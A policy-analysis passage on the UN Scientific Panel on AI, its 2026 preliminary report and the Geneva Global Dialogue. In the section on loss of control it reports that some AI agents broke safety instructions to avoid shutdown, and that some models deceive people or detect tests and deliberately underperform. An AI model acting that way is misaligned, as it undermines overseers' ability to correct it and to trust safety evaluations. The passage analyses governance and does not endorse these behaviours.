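The Scientific Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, the British-commissioned assessment of advanced AI, but the Panel's assessment and the Report have remained separate, as Pouget and colleagues had recommended.

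Bengio and Ressa explained the Panel's methods to the General Assembly on 19 June. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is a machine-generated transcript that includes interpreted speeches, so it is a better guide to positions than to exact words. The Panel had divided into seven working groups and met in person in Madrid in April. No member could veto the report. Any member could record a disagreement in it at the end of the drafting, but none did.

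The need for consensus moderated the report even without governments involved. Ressa said that forty people who have to agree "build toward the center", so governments should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Money was also a constraint, because the resolution relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. At the briefing, Bengio asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings.

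### What governments wanted from the Panel

More than 30 delegations spoke at the June briefing. Russia asked the most direct question about losing control of AI, which was how people could keep oversight of it given the development of "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that help to build more capable successors. Russia had opposed new AI bodies in 2024. It now thanked the Panel but insisted that the Panel's members keep to civilian AI and concentrate on inequality between countries.

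Algeria's delegate said experts were warning about systems that were "too powerful and too autonomous", and blamed competition between companies. Uganda called the Panel "a critical global early warning system" and Indonesia described it in similar terms, although governments had never given it that task. France urged the Panel's members not to be afraid to raise the alarm. These countries were at very different levels of development, so concern about advanced AI extended beyond the governments that had led the AI safety summits.

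The EU made the most practical request, proposing nine subjects for thematic briefs. They included cybersecurity and the malicious use of AI by non-state groups, as well as human rights due diligence, children, jobs and the benefits of AI.

India, by contrast, asked the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate. Its delegate accepted that risks deserved rigorous study but said they should not become "the sole focus" of the Panel's work. Morocco wanted to hear about what AI could do for development as well as its risks. The Republic of Korea said governance should be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven", though it also warned against waiting for harm to occur. None of the three disputed that advanced AI could be dangerous.

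Most of the other speakers concentrated on access to technology:

| Delegation | Main requests |
|---|---|
| G77 and China (Uruguay speaking) | Fair access to AI, finance, technology transfer and concrete recommendations |
| China | Narrower divides between rich and poor countries, open-source AI and no "AI Iron curtain" |
| Arab Group (Saudi Arabia speaking) | Each state's right to set its own AI policy |
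| United Kingdom | Research on how AI spreads, and no duplication of the International AI Safety Report |
| Kenya | Independent oversight and testing of AI systems, and attention to jobs, bias and privacy |
| Holy See | Careful study of technologies whose effects people cannot fully predict |

The United States did not speak. The United Kingdom asked the Panel not to duplicate the report devoted to advanced AI, which could have moved that subject out of the UN. Ressa replied that the Panel had relied on that report's synthesis of the evidence.

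Several delegations expected policy recommendations. Bengio told them there would be none, because recommendations would quickly politicise the Panel. In answer to Russia's question, he said that leading companies plan to build AI that designs its own successors, and that science does not yet know how to make sure such systems follow instructions. He admitted that the Panel's report dealt with self-improvement only "very briefly" and that the subject deserved more attention.

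### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Panel published its findings on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment. Its members write in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", a stronger warning than any in the Compact. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN, so the warning commits only the scientists, not governments.

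The report has a chapter of eight main findings and another with sections on seven fields. Advanced AI has a substantial place in both, but one that varies greatly by subject:

| Subject | Among the eight findings | Among the seven fields |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress and the difficulty of measuring it | One finding | The section on AI science |
| AI agents and loss of control | One finding | Parts of the sections on AI science, security and governance |
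| Cyber misuse | Part of the finding on agents | Part of the section on security, with a long case study |
| Biological misuse | None | One sentence in the cyber case study |
| Human rights, public information and children | Two findings | Two sections |
| Development and concentration of power | Four findings | Two sections |

#### Pace of capabilities

The Panel's evidence of rapid progress comes largely from two research groups, Epoch AI and METR. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI agent can complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need. That length doubled every 6.6 months until late 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards, so its yearly growth rose from about 3.5-fold to about sixfold. Epoch AI's index, which combines about 40 tests, has also risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before.

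The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel warns against reading too much into such figures. A score may overstate a model's ability if the model has memorised published answers, or understate it if the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately does worse. Some tests have also become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones.

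#### Loss of control

The report's case for taking loss of control seriously has several steps:

1. Companies are building agents that act with little supervision, because constant human checks would remove much of the gain in productivity.
2. Nobody can guarantee that these agents will follow instructions. In laboratory experiments, some have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
3. Some models can deceive people and detect tests, so a developer may fail to notice that a model is hiding its abilities or aims.
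4. AI already writes much of the code for new AI, reportedly 75% at some developers. This could speed up progress and leave less time to solve the earlier problems.

The third step matters most because safety tests could become less reliable just as the systems become more dangerous. The second step has weaker support. On models lying and cheating to avoid shutdown, the Panel cites a 2024 survey of research on AI deception rather than the experiments themselves. Such experiments show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. The Panel does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

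On the fourth step, the Panel reports that AI agents beat human researchers on AI engineering tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. It treats these results as a minimum because models had improved since the tests.

The Panel also addresses human oversight, which the Compact left undefined. It found that oversight is still not a measurable requirement with clear expectations about when people should intervene, whether they can reverse an action and who is accountable. Adding a human reviewer at the end of a process does not automatically improve the result. The Panel suggests reserving people's attention for uncertain cases, ethical judgements and work that a computer cannot check. A government that wanted to make paragraph 55(d) of the Compact more specific could start from this passage.

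#### Cyber and biological misuse

The strongest evidence of a dangerous AI ability comes from computer security. The Panel describes how Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, found flaws that human experts had missed for decades. One, a 27-year-old error in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. In another case, an AI model turned known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into reliable ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine.

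Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and the Panel warns that developers largely design their own safety tests. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides a useful check. It fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and, with the help of advanced models, 423 in April 2026. Defenders benefited here, but an attacker could use the same ability on software that has not yet been fixed.

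The Panel's report devotes a single paragraph, in a list of gaps in the evidence, to biological misuse, which is central to many arguments about catastrophic AI risk. The Panel states that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. It adds that military aspects of chemical and biological misuse fall outside its mandate. The caution may be justified, since detailed tests for such misuse are often confidential. Still, a health ministry would learn little from the report about which models to worry about or what safeguards to ask for.

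#### Human rights and the remedies proposed

The evidence on human rights more often concerns harm that has already happened. The report gives an estimate of 1.2 million children in 11 countries whose images were manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. It also discusses discrimination, surveillance, and deaths linked to chatbots that encouraged suicidal users.

This part of the report also has the more developed remedies. The members recommend human rights due diligence and impact assessments throughout an AI system's life, and point to a method drawn from more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities. For agents, they write that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting need to account for who controls a system. The Compact left out incident reporting, among other subjects, but the Panel was able to bring it back under the general word "risks".

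The Panel names the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance as likely subjects for its planned thematic briefs, followed by uses of AI in space, quantum technology, law and finance. The list is not final, but it does not focus on frontier models. It omits loss of control and both of the EU's suggestions, cybersecurity and malicious use.

The co-chairs were blunter in their own statements. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause "catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa said the risks to societies, security and "our species" were too high.

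### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue, chaired by El Salvador and Estonia, took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) set aside an hour for the Panel to present its findings, followed by three hours of high-level speeches titled "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all".

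The organisers grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four themes, listed on a page by the United Nations:

- the opportunities and effects of AI;
- divides between countries in access and skills;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with the compatibility of national rules;
- human rights, together with transparency and human oversight.

Human oversight therefore came under human rights rather than safety. This makes sense for a court or hospital that uses AI to make decisions about people, but is less suited to discussing an agent that hides its abilities from its developer.

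In his opening speech, Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Governments had left the term "frontier" out of the Compact. Safety was the first of his four priorities, ahead of human rights, help for developing countries and environmental transparency. But his only detailed proposal on safety was a pledge to protect children, with rules on testing, sexual images and users in distress. He did not propose a process for agreeing on the frontier baselines.

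Guterres also pointed out that the same models and chips were in use on battlefields. He called for a ban on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue's limit to civilian AI kept the subject off its agenda. Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, answered critics of the UN's role by saying that the Charter's commitment to solving international economic and social problems gave the UN a mandate on AI.

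Bengio told the delegates that there were still no technical guarantees that AI would follow human instructions, norms or laws. He called the current path "seriously dangerous" and said this was his own opinion. Ressa chose three examples from the report: medical mistranslations in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia; the OpenBSD flaw; and the death of a 14-year-old boy after months of conversations with a chatbot. Only the OpenBSD example concerned the most advanced models, and it was the one she said nobody in the room could be sure of controlling.

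The meeting's outcome was a summary by its co-chairs, which governments did not negotiate. The short version in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, lists four areas where views were converging:

1. AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh opportunities against risks and build their own capacity.
2. The need for investment and cooperation to narrow divides in computing power, data and skills.
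3. Respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems, and in particular the protection of children.
4. International cooperation, with the UN as a distinctive place to convene it.

None of the four areas of agreement refers to frontier models, loss of control or catastrophic harm, although the Panel had presented evidence on all three. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI had been one of the Dialogue's four themes but, unlike human rights, did not become a separate area of agreement.

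Outside groups also tended to ask for other things. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) called for finance and measurable progress on existing promises. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praised the co-chairs' work and recommended a more inclusive and rights-based approach for the second meeting. Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) described the meeting as a rare opportunity when other avenues for cooperation were shrinking.

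Smaller groups did some of the more specialised work. At talks France hosted that summer, advanced economies discussed sharing information about AI incidents, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. France had invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners, but most UN members were absent.

The Compact's general reference to "risks" allowed the Panel to write about loss of control. Its members probably chose to do so because of their own expertise, Bengio's role and the existence of the International AI Safety Report, since another group could have met the same mandate with a report on jobs and bias. Frontier risk remained marginal in the Dialogue, where governments set the priorities and the broad mandate gave nobody a reason to put frontier models ahead of development or children's safety.

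More specific wording might have changed this. A resolution that named loss of control would have given the Panel a clearer duty, but it might not have passed by consensus. India was already using the agreed balance between opportunities and risks to argue against too much attention to danger. The general wording at least produced a scientific body whose warnings reached every government, including those that had never attended an AI safety summit.

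### The review of the Compact

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. On 16 October 2026, Baerbock's successor as President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea. They will also lead the consultations on common priorities, a task the chairs in Geneva did not have.

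Whatever governments agree will feed into the Compact's high-level review, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide then whether to continue the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue. Governments could therefore change the Panel's mandate while its first members are still serving their three-year terms.

The Panel plans to publish its first full annual report in 2027, in time to inform the New York meeting. If the report covers biological misuse and self-improving AI in more depth, Williams and Cha will have stronger grounds to propose frontier risk as one of the shared priorities.
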